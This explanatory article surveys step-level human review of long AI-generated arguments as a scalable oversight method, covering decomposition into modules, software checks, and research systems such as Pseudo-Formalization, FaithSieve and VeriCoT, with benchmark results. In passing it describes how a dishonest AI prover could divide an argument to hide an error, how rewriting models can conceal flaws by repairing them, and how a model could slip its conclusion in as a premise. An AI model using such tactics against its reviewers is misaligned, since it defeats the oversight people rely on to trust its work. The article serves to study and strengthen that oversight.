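# Step-level human review of AI-generated arguments

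## What step-level review is and why it is proposed

Step-level human review is a method for checking long AI-generated arguments. A person or a program divides the argument into single inferences. Software checks whatever a fixed rule can settle, such as sums and references, and people judge the remaining inferences one at a time, usually without reading the rest of the argument. A rule chosen in advance then combines the verdicts into one for the whole argument. AI safety researchers study the method because it might let people supervise systems whose work they could not check as a whole.

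In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person who must accept or reject the claim of a language model's argument that they could not have produced themselves, such as a derivation of many steps or an audit of a long schedule. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, because an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, which found that a model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that were convincing. They therefore leave the model's inner workings aside and ask whether a person can check the content of the argument. They call the AI system the prover, a term from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful and possibly dishonest party tries to convince a weaker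 one.

An argument can be too long for even an expert to review well. Safety engineers know this from assurance cases, the structured arguments manufacturers use to try to show regulators that a system is acceptably safe. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do, and the effort of finding the argument in so much material can lead them to review it superficially and focus on presentation. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, reports that Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined, and that the two reviewers of each case differed considerably in the flaws they detected. Three cases are a small sample,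 but they suggest that having people carefully read the whole argument, the obvious alternative to step-level review, is not very reliable.

The wider aim is scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people could not check unaided. Definitions differ over what limits supervision. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on using limited human attention effectively in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield quote both definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) and think that attention is running out first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and the volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output exceeds what experts can understand.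 Bodkin and colleagues also know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scalable oversight in its research agenda, with the warning that the same techniques could help developers build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

### Arguments, steps and soundness

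An argument is a set of premises and steps offered to support one conclusion. A premise is a statement that the argument relies on but does not derive. A step draws one new conclusion from premises or earlier conclusions, and it is the unit that a reviewer judges.

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, but it gives no reason to believe its conclusion because its premises are false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true.

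An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw refutes the argument but not the claim. Language models often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark study in which correct answers resting on invalid reasoning reached a share of 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. This may not matter to someone who wants only the answer, but it matters a good deal to someone who has no way other than the argument to know whether the answer is right.

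Many arguments outside mathematics have premises that only make the conclusion probable, and some safety engineers hold that assurance cases are inherently of this kind. Rushby argues instead that the uncertainty belongs in the premises, and that the conclusion should follow deductively from them. If he is right, a reviewer can judge each step as valid or invalid, and all the doubt lies in a list of premises that people can examine. Otherwise, the reviewer has to judge how strongly each step holds, and a long chain of fairly good steps may support its conclusion rather weakly.

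### Three jobs, two of them with owners

Checking an argument involves confirming its structure and calculations, judging whether each step holds, and judging whether the whole answers the question asked. Reviewers of assurance cases already divide their work roughly this way. In Kelly's 2007 procedure, as described by Yu and colleagues, reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its form and whether it is sufficiently expressed, and finally criticize its substance.

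The proposal has software check structure and calculation. A mechanical check is a test that software carries out by a fixed rule, such as recomputing a sum, looking up a reference, or confirming that a statement follows logically from others. Rushby (2013) makes the clearest case for this in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*. He distinguishes logic doubt (doubt about the reasoning) from epistemic doubt (doubt about our knowledge of the system and its surroundings). He argues that software can largely remove logic doubt, so that people can use their judgment where it is needed instead of on "an essentially clerical task". In his scheme, each premise has a marker that becomes true only when a reviewer accepts the supporting evidence. Where no formal derivation is available, the record may contain a rule amounting to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached.

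Rushby's division depends on formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into a logical language that software can process. Most arguments from a language model are written in prose, and no fixed rule settles whether one English sentence supports another. In step-level review, people must therefore check the inferences as well as the premises, which is more of the work than Rushby intended them to do.

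Several systems from 2026 divide the work similarly but put a model between the mechanical checks and the people. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a scheme for publishing research in which software first applies pass-or-fail tests to structure and references. A model then audits whether the evidence justifies the claims, and human reviewers come last, settling, among other things, the findings that authors contest. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a workflow for translating mathematics into formal language in which automated auditors fix simple mistakes, such as a wrong convention, and leave harder issues, such as a hidden assumption, to an expert. If a theorem fails the automated check, for instance because the source contains a misprint, only a human may mark it as verified.

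Some evidence supports this division of work between AI and human reviewers. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI comments on the files that instruct AI agents. Structure and formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI comments and 2.8% of the human ones, while human comments more often concerned judgments for which no external standard exists. In 109 of 139 cases where both had reviewed a change containing AI-written instructions, the AI review missed at least one substantive concern that a human then caught. However, instruction files are not arguments, and a purpose-built AI reviewer might find more than the ones in the study, which were observed in ordinary use.

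It is not obvious who should judge whether the whole argument answers the question. Software can confirm that the last line follows from the earlier ones without any information about what the questioner wanted. A reviewer who sees one step does not see the last line and may not see the question. The questioner sees both but is the person who could not follow the argument. Logicians have long called this failure missing the point, or *ignoratio elenchi*. *Part Three* of an open textbook on reasoning notes that it is hardest to detect when the conclusion bears indirectly on the question but does not fully address it. Lee and Hockenmaier find the same gap in the evaluation of models' reasoning, where a step can be valid but contribute nothing to the answer. Even a full formal proof does not establish that the conclusion answers the question. Rushby verified a version of Anselm's ontological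 argument by machine, which gave him a formally correct proof of the existence of God, but he expects most readers will want to look closely at its premises and at how he formalised its conclusion.

### An example

The following case is invented. An engineer asks an AI system whether a controller will shut a valve in time when the pressure in a tank passes its limit. The system replies that the valve closes within 10 seconds, and offers this argument:

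1. Premise: the controller reads the pressure sensor every 2 seconds (design specification).
2. Premise: the valve takes 1 second to close (manufacturer's manual).
3. Step, from line 1: the controller detects the excess pressure within 2 seconds.
4. Step, from lines 2 and 3: the valve closes within 3 seconds.
5. Step, from line 4: the valve closes within 10 seconds.

| Line | What software can check | What a person must judge |
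|---|---|---|
| 1 | The specification exists and contains the figure | Whether the figure describes this controller as installed |
| 2 | The manual exists and contains the figure | Whether the manual supports 1 second for this valve in these conditions |
| 3 | The line it relies on exists | Whether reading every 2 seconds means detecting within 2 seconds |
| 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Whether anything else takes time between detection and closing |
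| 5 | 3 is less than 10 | Nothing further |

Suppose the manual's figure is for a smaller model, and the installed valve needs 9 seconds. Every mechanical check still passes and the inferences are as good as before, but the true total is 11 seconds, so the claim is false. To catch this, someone has to open the manual and compare the model number with the valve on the pipe.

Line 4 can also contain a smaller error. A reviewer who knows the hardware may rightly reject the step as written because the controller needs a moment to send its command. The argument leaves 7 seconds to spare, so the claim probably still holds. How to treat such a rejection depends on the rule for combining verdicts.

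The engineer asked whether the valve will shut *in time*. The argument establishes at most that it will shut within 10 seconds. None of the five lines addresses whether the tank can withstand 10 seconds of excess pressure, and nobody who reviews them one at a time has a reason to ask.

### From Leibniz to factored cognition

The hope of settling arguments by rule goes back at least to Leibniz, who imagined two philosophers in a dispute taking up their pencils like accountants and saying "Let us calculate". Rushby presents his proposal as a modern application of that vision, restricted to the reasoning in a safety case. The restriction is wise because calculation can settle what follows from the premises but can't resolve disagreements about the premises themselves.

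The human half of step-level review comes from a more recent idea, factored cognition, which means breaking a difficult piece of thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks for people who do not know what the whole is for. The research organisation Ought introduced it with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. A person with a computer has 15 minutes to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. This person can answer more questions than they could alone. If every copy has 100 assistants in turn, the second layer has 10,000, and one can ask which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach however many layers there are. Ought's interest was partly practical, because machine learning can imitate small recorded acts of deliberation, and using the imitation repeatedly might scale them up, as Paul Christiano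 proposed in Iterated Distillation and Amplification, his approach to AI alignment.

Step-level review requires less than this, because the prover has already found the argument and people only have to evaluate it. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) describes the general question as when a group can accomplish a complex task even though each member has minimal context. Ought (2020) tried the idea on short arguments about film reviews, and hoped that judges would eventually be able to spot-check experts' arguments in completely unfamiliar fields.

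Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that a series of small checks can meet a reviewer's error targets when one large check with the same total effort cannot. In their example, five small randomised checks of the product of two matrices meet the targets, but multiplying the matrices out does not. The result holds only if each small check is enough easier than the large one to make up for getting only a share of the effort. Each added check also adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. The mental effort assigned to each check in the example is an assumption, so the result shows when splitting would help but not whether real arguments and real reviewers meet that condition.

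That has to come from evidence about the parts. How much of an argument in ordinary language can software check, and does passing that check mean what it appears to mean? How often do people who see little else of the argument accept a wrong step (a false pass) or reject a sound one (a false alarm)? Which errors do both software and people miss because they lie in something the argument never mentions?

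## Cutting an argument into steps that can be judged alone

A reviewer can judge a step alone only if everything the step depends on comes with it. Ordinary prose seldom includes all of this, even in mathematics, as the computer scientist Leslie Lamport has argued for decades. His *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) gives the example of a four-sentence proof from a calculus textbook by Michael Spivak. It proves that a function whose derivative is positive throughout an interval increases on that interval. The proof begins by choosing two points a and b in the interval, with a smaller than b. A reviewer who saw only this sentence would be right to reject it, because an interval may contain only one point. Someone who reads the whole proof can see that the mistake does no harm, since a function can fail to increase only if there are two points to compare.

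Lamport's remedy is the structured proof, in which every statement has a number and a justification that names the facts it uses. A justification can itself be a list of numbered statements, so the proof forms a hierarchy, and the last statement at each level has to show that the others imply that level's goal. Spivak's proof lacks this final statement. It ends with f(b) > f(a), and students have to work out why that proves the theorem. In his note on *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport recalls that he adopted the style because, with ordinary lemmas, he could no longer keep track of what he had and had not proved.

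At each point in a structured proof there is a current goal and a set of usable facts, as Lamport (2022), in *Making Math More Rigorous*, puts it. For a step that has to stand alone, that comes to five items. Here they are for line 4 of the valve argument:

| Item | Line 4 |
|---|---|
| Premises | The valve takes 1 second to close (line 2) |
| Earlier results it uses | The controller detects the excess pressure within 2 seconds (line 3) |
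| Definitions in force | Detection time runs from the moment the pressure passes its limit; closing time runs from the moment the valve receives its command |
| Conclusion | The valve closes within 3 seconds of the pressure passing its limit |
| Justification | 2 + 1 = 3 |

With the definitions written out, even a reviewer who does not know the hardware can see that the controller's command is missing from the sum.

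### Pseudo-Formalization

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic procedure that uses a similar layout. A language model rewrites a mathematical proof as a set of modules, then judges each module separately. A module is a triple (P, c, π), where P is a set of premises, c is a conclusion and π is the proof of c. The modules give the proof some of the structure of a formal proof, but all three parts are in ordinary mathematical language, so nothing has to be translated into a formal language such as Lean.

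Two records connect the modules. One is the dependency graph, which has an arrow from each module to every module whose conclusion its proof uses. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Otherwise two modules could each use the other's conclusion, and both would pass review even though neither conclusion had been proved.

The scope forest records which modules inherit assumptions from which. Suppose a proof treats odd and even values of m separately. Everything inside the odd case may use the assumption that m is odd, and nothing outside it may. A module has at most one parent in the forest, so it cannot inherit conflicting assumptions from two parents. The premises available to module i are its own and those of all its ancestors:

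P_i ∪ ⋃ P_j, taken over every ancestor j of i.

Lamport has a similar rule for citations in structured proofs. Step 3.3.4 may use steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not step 2.4.1, because its proof may rest on assumptions that no longer apply.

The definition so far would allow a model to put an entire proof into one module. Barkallah and colleagues therefore also require a *good* Pseudo-Formal proof to have short modules and a shallow scope forest. If no part of a module is longer than L characters and no chain of inheritance is longer than D, the text needed to judge one module is at most proportional to L(L + D + 1), however long the whole proof is. That text includes at most D ancestors and at most L cited modules, since each citation takes up at least one character. With L at 2,000 and D at 3, this generous bound comes to about four million characters. In practice the modules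 were far smaller, and on competition problems their size did not grow with the length of the proof.

The model first checks the modules that cite nothing, then checks each remaining module only after everything it cites. For each module, it receives the premises, conclusion and proof, the inherited assumptions, and the statements of the cited modules without their proofs. It treats the cited conclusions as true but must confirm that their conditions hold where the proof uses them. Because it always treats them as true, no verdict depends on another, and the checks could run in any order or all at once. *TLA+ Proofs* (2012) describes the same independence in software for Lamport's formal language TLA+, whose users can work on the parts of a proof in any order. Checking cited modules first is still useful if a reviewer wants to stop at the first failure.

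A solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows why a step has to come with the statements of the results it cites. An earlier lemma in the solution establishes that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. The proof of Lemma 5.1 uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That claim is stronger, because the set {1, −2} contains no number together with its negative, but its elements have different signs. The model rejected Lemma 5.1 because it had the earlier statement to compare with. A reviewer who received the lemma with only the name of the cited result would have had to trust the paraphrase.

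The calibrator, a last model call after the modules, receives the objections and the original proof. It discards objections that arise only from the rewriting and reports where the errors are in the original. The whole procedure runs several times, and an error counts as found if any run reports it.

### Tests on three benchmarks

Barkallah and colleagues compared this procedure with direct judging, in which the same model reads the whole proof and lists its errors. They measured recall, the share of real errors that a method finds, and precision, the share of its objections that match real errors.

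| Benchmark | Contents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 AI solutions to competition problems; 780 of 1,860 steps wrong | About 0.9 for both methods after 8 runs | Better for Pseudo-Formalization at equal recall, with 28% fewer false objections per proof after 8 runs |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers with 109 known errors | Roughly 0.6 after 8 runs, higher for Pseudo-Formalization | Low for both, but understated |
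| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI proofs of research problems with 24 errors | 0.66 against 0.54 for direct judging, 1 run | 0.77 against 0.76, 1 run |

The labels for the competition problems come from *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025). They took 80 recent problems from ten olympiads, collected solutions from three leading models of the time, and had mathematicians label every step, which took more than 500 hours. To pass, a step had to be both correct and sufficiently supported. They also tested 29 models as verifiers, and the weaker ones accepted nearly every step. One of these accepted a step that stated a general claim after proving it for a single input, an error much like the one in Lemma 5.1. By the mathematicians' labels, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

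On this benchmark, Pseudo-Formalization mainly reduced false alarms on individual steps. For the simpler question of whether a proof contains any error, it had much better recall, though not always better precision.

The known errors in the research papers are those that authors later corrected and mentioned in a revision note. Some did not affect the main results, but one left the author unsure whether the main result was true. Authors do not know of every error in their papers, so some apparent false alarms may be real errors. However, an objection counted as a success if it fell anywhere inside the theorem containing the known error, even if it did not identify that error. When Barkallah and colleagues required a closer match on a subset of 35 papers, the advantage of Pseudo-Formalization grew.

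FirstProofGradingBench avoids both problems, because expert referees described what was wrong as well as where. But it is very small, so the difference between 0.66 and 0.54 is only about three of the 24 errors. A model also decided whether each objection matched a referee's, and when the team checked eight of the matches the model had accepted, they disagreed with two. All three benchmarks show an improvement, but its size on research mathematics is quite uncertain.

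For this last benchmark, both methods added a separate first check of whether the submission proves the problem as posed, or only a special case or a weaker statement. In the Pseudo-Formal version, a model compares the original problem with the final theorem and its proof, assuming the supporting results are true.

### Steps graded without their surroundings

Pseudo-Formalization divides the judging into small tasks and rewrites the steps so that each contains what is needed to judge it. To separate the effects of these two changes, Barkallah and colleagues also had the model grade the original steps of Hard2Verify one at a time. In one version, the model received the full solution and judged one designated step; in the other, it received only that step and the problem statement.

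Grading in isolation was worse on both precision and recall, whatever the number of runs. With four runs it scored .730 and .610, apparently for precision and recall respectively. Grading with the full solution in view gave fewer false alarms than direct judging but also found fewer errors. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall of one direct-judging call. The number of pieces was almost the same as in Pseudo-Formalization (9.3 steps per solution, against 9.9 modules), so the improvement comes at least partly from the rewriting and not just from dividing the work.

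Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, which makes the figures for isolated steps look worse than they should. A reviewer who sees only one step cannot know about the earlier error, and may correctly approve a sound inference from a false premise. Such an approval lowers recall, and it can lower precision too, because it reduces the number of correct objections but not the number of false ones. But it would do no harm in a scheme that rejects the whole argument once someone finds the original error. The experiment still shows that a sentence cut out of a solution is a poor substitute for a module.

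Another variant, more troubling for step-level review, made the calibrator accept every objection to a module as genuine, and the results fell below those of direct judging. Inherited errors may again explain some of the shortfall, since a verifier that assumes the cited results are correct will not report them. Normally, though, the calibrator rereads the original proof, throws out false alarms and can add errors that the module checks missed. The good results therefore come from a system in which a model sees the whole proof before the final verdict, and we cannot tell from them how well module verdicts would do without that review.

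### Putting people in the model's place

No person judged a module in any of these experiments. The mathematicians who labelled Hard2Verify worked through entire solutions and had the official answers available. Ought's experiments are closer to human review of modules, because people in them judged parts of a tree of claims.

The format is the main thing that carries over to human review. A person needs the same items as a model and can follow the same instructions to judge only this conclusion, and to accept the cited results but check that they apply. In the competition and arXiv tests, the model had to classify each objection as a genuine gap, an acceptable omission or a slip that a small local correction would fix. These categories would also be useful to human reviewers, who couldn't report such differences if they could only accept or reject a step.

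The argument for short modules applies less well to human reviewers. Barkallah and colleagues expect short modules to help because language models do worse as their input grows. People also struggle with long texts, but shortening a module about von Neumann algebras doesn't make it easier for someone who knows nothing about them. A person who reviews several modules from one argument will also remember some of them, whereas each model call starts afresh. This memory may help the reviewer spot a mismatch between modules, or lead them to fill a gap without noticing.

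Eight runs of about ten modules each require about 80 judgments per solution. This is cheap when a model does the judging. The Hard2Verify test cost $264 for all 200 solutions, about nine times as much as direct judging. More than half of the money went to rewriting the proofs and checking the rewrites. If people were the reviewers, the judging would surely cost the most, and few projects could afford to repeat it eight times.

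### Flaws that disappear in the rewriting

All of this assumes that the modules contain the argument the prover gave. A decomposition divides an argument into steps and records which steps depend on which. It is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original, including any errors.

A model that rewrites a flawed argument may hide the flaws by repairing them. In the olympiad example, it could have replaced "all nonzero elements have the same sign" with the weaker statement that the earlier lemma supports. Lemma 5.1 would then look correct, and the error would show up only if a later module still relied on the stronger claim. In the valve argument, the model might add the premise that the command reaches the valve without delay. The reviewer would then see a premise instead of a gap, and might assume that somebody else had checked it.

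These repairs are more dangerous than errors that the rewriting introduces, because reviewers don't object to an error that has been repaired, so nobody has a reason to check the original. When the rewriting introduces an error, a reviewer objects, and someone can dismiss the objection after comparing it with the original.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, measured how often this stage loses errors. The FaithSieve system looks for the first error in a written proof. It cuts each step into smaller ones and uses Lean for some of them. Lean is a proof assistant, software that accepts a formal proof only if every inference follows its rules. Two experts independently examined 50 decompositions. One found that the first error had survived in 42 of them, and the other found that it had survived in 43. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on 43, or 86%. With a sample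 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 93%.

If the smaller steps did not contain the other 14% of errors, even perfect reviewers of those steps could not find them. FaithSieve as a whole did better. On 350 olympiad-style problems, it accepted only 8 of the 197 wrong proofs. This is probably because a wrong proof often contains more than one error, and because the model searching for suspicious steps also sees the original proof. A person who receives only a rewritten step could not compare it with the original.

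Both teams instruct the model not to repair the argument. Wang and colleagues forbid it to correct mathematical errors and tell it to preserve decisive words such as "only", "all" and "unique". They also run a separate check for changed constants, claims that have become stronger or weaker, and cuts that make an inference look better justified than it was. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare every module with the original and return unfaithful ones for rewriting. For the First Proof problems, they added a check on the whole text, because comparing module by module can miss a definition or caveat that no module contains.

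It is hard to say how well such checks work. On Hard2Verify, leaving out the faithfulness check made the results only slightly worse. Perhaps most rewrites were already faithful, or perhaps the calibrator, which sees the original, compensated for those that weren't. If three attempts fail the check, the procedure uses the unfaithful version anyway. In the First Proof test, the calibrator was also not allowed to report errors in modules that had drawn no objection, so it could not report a flaw in the original that the rewriting had repaired.

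Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence from a related task, checking whether a statement in Lean means the same as the English one. Their model-based check accepted 105 of 115 faithful statements, but also 13 of 20 unfaithful ones. Comparing two English texts may be easier, but it would still be unwise to rely on a model's approval alone. A person could also compare a sample of modules with the original, since reviewers who judge single steps can't check whether the two match.

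Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write their proofs as modules from the start. Reviewers would then not have to trust a translation, because they would be reading the original argument. But the prover would choose where to divide the argument, and a dishonest prover could choose divisions that make an error hard to see.

### How large a step should be

A large step can hide an error in the middle. If an argument goes from a to b and then from b to c, a checker who establishes directly that a implies c has confirmed neither inference. Wang and colleagues tested the effect by making FaithSieve work with the original steps instead of its smaller units. The share of proofs for which it gave the right answer (the first wrong step, or "correct" for a sound proof) fell from 81.43% to 60.86%, below the 72.29% the same model achieved by reading the proof without FaithSieve. This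 was the largest drop from any change they tried, though it may overstate the value of small steps because the rest of the system was designed for them.

Smaller steps mean more steps to judge. FaithSieve produced 15.6 units per olympiad proof on average, and about one proof in ten had 27 or more. Each cut also creates a link to check. If one inference is split in two, reviewers must judge both halves and whether together they yield the original conclusion. When a proof splits into cases, each case can be sound even though the cases don't cover every possibility. The error in Lemma 5.1 was also in a link, between a result and its use.

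The remedy is to make each link a separate step. Wang and colleagues do this for case splits, where the claim to check is that the cases are exhaustive. If a step both introduces a new fact and changes what remains to be proved, they check the fact first, so that it cannot be used as a premise before anyone has examined it. Lamport's closing statement at each level does the same for the claim that the results together prove the theorem, which a reviewer can then reject.

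Lamport advises cutting an argument into smaller steps until everything seems obvious, then going one level deeper. He finds proofs easiest to read with about 4 to 10 steps per level. His structured version of Spivak's short proof takes about 40% more space than the original, before he expands any step further. Users of the TLA+ tools have a clearer stopping point, because they divide a step until an automatic prover can handle it. One typical proof of 1,100 lines contains 100 steps that have subproofs of their own. There is no such test for people, because what is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a first-year student. The right step size therefore depends on the reviewers, and a decomposition made for experts may be useless to anyone else.

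More detail does not necessarily make an argument easier to read, as *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) points out. It quotes a referee who found one of Lamport's long proofs "very tedious" and complained that the proofs did not separate trivial manipulations from surprising ones. Another referee, whom the editor found specifically to read the proofs, thought the structure very helpful "if read top-down", which means starting with the main statements and opening the lower levels only where there is some doubt. A reviewer who receives a single step from the bottom of the hierarchy cannot read this way, and so gets the tedious detail without the overview that made it bearable.

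## What software can check in an argument written in ordinary language

Small steps are tedious to read, but software can check some of the detail in them. How much it can check depends on how the argument is written. It can find a broken reference if the steps are in a numbered list, but it can test whether one statement follows from another only if both are written in a logical language.

| Check | What the software needs | What a pass guarantees | What can still be wrong |
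|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Numbered steps with their references | Every reference leads to an existing line, and no line supports itself through others | A step can cite a line that does not support it |
| Calculation | The formula or code, and its inputs | The result follows from those inputs | It may be the wrong formula, or the wrong inputs |
| Quotation | The text of the source | The quoted words occur there | The surrounding text may change what they mean |
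| Entailment | Premises and conclusion as logical formulas | The formal conclusion is true whenever the formal premises are | The formulas may not mean what the sentences mean |

### Structure, calculation and quotation

A program that looks for broken references and circular support works only on labels, so it cannot catch a premise that repeats the conclusion in different words.

A language model can look for the same faults, but less dependably. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) used 112 complete argument graphs (diagrams of what supports what) that people had drawn for short texts. They made 404 faulty copies with one defect each, such as a reference to a missing statement or a loop of support. The model they tested found nearly all the defects, including 97% of the loops. But it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and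 it changed its verdict on about 6% of the correct graphs when given the same graph again. An ordinary program makes neither mistake unless it has a bug. The program took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took almost three seconds. The graphs had at most ten nodes, so the model may do worse on long arguments.

Software that applies fixed rules can catch only the errors those rules cover. Each argument in these graphs also had a label for its type, but Bąba and Chudziak had not given the software a list of permitted labels. It therefore could not detect that 24 of the 112 graphs the model produced itself contained labels that do not name a recognised type of argument.

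Software can easily repeat a calculation, but a person still has to judge whether it is the right one. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) warn in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* of code that tests an identity only for a = 2 and b = 3 when the claim covers all values. A program can also reproduce a statistical result exactly even though the analysis excluded different data from what the paper describes. Tests can also miss errors in code. When researchers made the tests in a standard programming benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions previously counted as correct failed.

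Software checks a quotation by searching the source for the quoted words. Suppose a valve's manual says that "at full supply pressure the valve closes in 1 second". An argument that quotes only "the valve closes in 1 second" passes this check, even if the supply pressure at the plant is much lower. A model could compare the quotation with the whole passage, but that would require judgment rather than a fixed rule.

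### Testing whether a step follows

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that tests the inferences in a model's written reasoning, including reasoning about law and medicine. It takes the steps in order and treats each one as follows:

1. **Translation.** A language model turns the sentence into a formula of first-order logic, the standard logical language for statements about objects and their properties. It reuses the vocabulary of earlier steps and adds new terms where necessary. If several attempts fail, the step counts as untranslatable.
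2. **Contradiction.** Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, tests whether the new formula conflicts with what the argument has established so far.
3. **Entailment.** Z3 looks for a situation in which everything established is true and the new formula is false. If there is none, the step follows.
4. **Missing premises.** If the step neither conflicts nor follows, a model suggests premises from the question, the accompanying documents or common sense. The system translates them, discards any that contradict the argument so far, and repeats the entailment test. A step that still does not follow counts as ungrounded.

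At the end, the system lists the premises in plain language, with the origin of each, so that a person or another model can judge them.

Feng and colleagues work through an example in which a document sets out who qualifies for a benefit. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, qualifies in 2023.

| Step | Premise the system adds | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
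| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth | Common sense |
| 3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
| 4. Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None | |

Step 2 follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18, and step 3 follows because anyone 18 or younger is under 21. If step 4 had denied that Charlie qualifies, Z3 would have found a contradiction.

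If step 2 had put Charlie at no more than 15, Z3 would find the step unsupported, because the common-sense premise sets only an upper limit on his age. Feng and colleagues write that the system would also report a contradiction in this case, but it could do so only if the list included a lower limit, for instance that a person's age is at least the current year minus their year of birth minus one. The errors the solver can detect therefore depend on which premises a model happens to have written down.

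Z3 has tested the inferences in this argument, so a person has to judge only the three premises and whether the formulas mean the same as the sentences. A reviewer could notice that the context Feng and colleagues print with the translation states that Charlie lives with Bob, but not that Bob is his parent, which appears only in the model's reasoning. The formula for living together also has no date, although the formula for age does. If Charlie moved in with Bob in 2024, the formulas would still imply that he qualified in 2023.

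### How often arguments pass

Feng and colleagues tested the system on ProofWriter (questions about small sets of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about tax law). Precision here means the share of validated arguments whose final answer was right. The last column is calculated from their other figures.

| Test set | Arguments validated | Precision | Right answers among all arguments | Right answers among those not validated |
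|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | About 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | About 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | About 79% |

A pass is most informative on ProofWriter, whose sentences are already close to logic. On the biomedical questions, arguments that passed had right answers only about three percentage points more often than arguments in general. A failure is even less informative there, because four in five of the arguments that failed also had the right answer.

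An argument that reaches the right answer through a false premise or a mistranslated step still counts as a success for the system, so this kind of precision does not show whether the reasoning was good. The premises are especially suspect because nearly every argument that passes depends on premises a model added. With premise generation switched off, the system validated only 3.3% of the arguments on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. When another model judged the added premises, it accepted 87.3% of those that supposedly came from the BioASQ sources and 83.9% of the common-sense ones on SARA.

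Feng and colleagues also let the model revise its reasoning when the system flagged problems. On ProofWriter, the share of validated arguments rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of right answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two sets, the share of validated arguments rose by eight to ten points and the share of right answers by about one. The revisions seem mainly to have made the reasoning easier to validate. These tests used a model from 2024, and a current one would probably translate more steps.

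Better translation will not help with sentences that have no formal counterpart. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) treated each sentence of a mathematical solution as a claim to verify. A small language model translated the sentence for the proof assistant Isabelle, with up to ten further attempts if it failed. The system was tested on correct solutions to school-level word problems. It fully verified only 27.9% of them, and in about half it could not verify a single step. If a failure counted as an objection, the other 72% would have been false alarms. The small model and a very basic library of known results explain some of the failures, but Hu and colleagues think the main obstacle is the prose, because many of the steps cannot be turned into provable statements at all.

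One of Hu and colleagues' examples includes the sentence "Make sure you see why this is the case", which claims nothing. It also justifies a step only after using it. They edited 100 number theory solutions by hand to remove such obstacles, and the share that passed completely rose from 6% to 12%. However, in this example they also deleted "This is the set of solutions to our original congruence", which claims that the algebra neither lost nor added any solutions. Before software skips a sentence it can't translate, someone should check that the argument doesn't need it. A safer option, available in StepProof's interface, is to put the step on hold and carry on. The step then appears in yellow, so unverified steps remain visible.

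### Telling bad translation from bad reasoning

A solver's approval of an argument may make a bad premise look better than it is. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, point out that a valid derivation from a premise that misrepresents its source is just as convincing as reasoning that a model made up. In the worst case, the model adds the conclusion as a premise. VeriCoT's logical tests would not prevent this, so only whoever judges the premises could object. VeriCoT's first premise about Charlie is identical to the step it supports, and a model could "support" his eligibility in the same way.

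Li and colleagues' system therefore does not let a model enter as a premise anything that the rules should derive. It would accept Charlie's year of birth but not his eligibility. It also compares premises with the source and gives no answer when two separate translations lead to different results. On questions about contracts, comparing premises with the source removed a quarter of the wrong answers that one model still gave when two translations agreed, but the system also answered fewer questions. The other three quarters got through, possibly because a model that checks a premise can misread the source in the same way as the model that wrote it.

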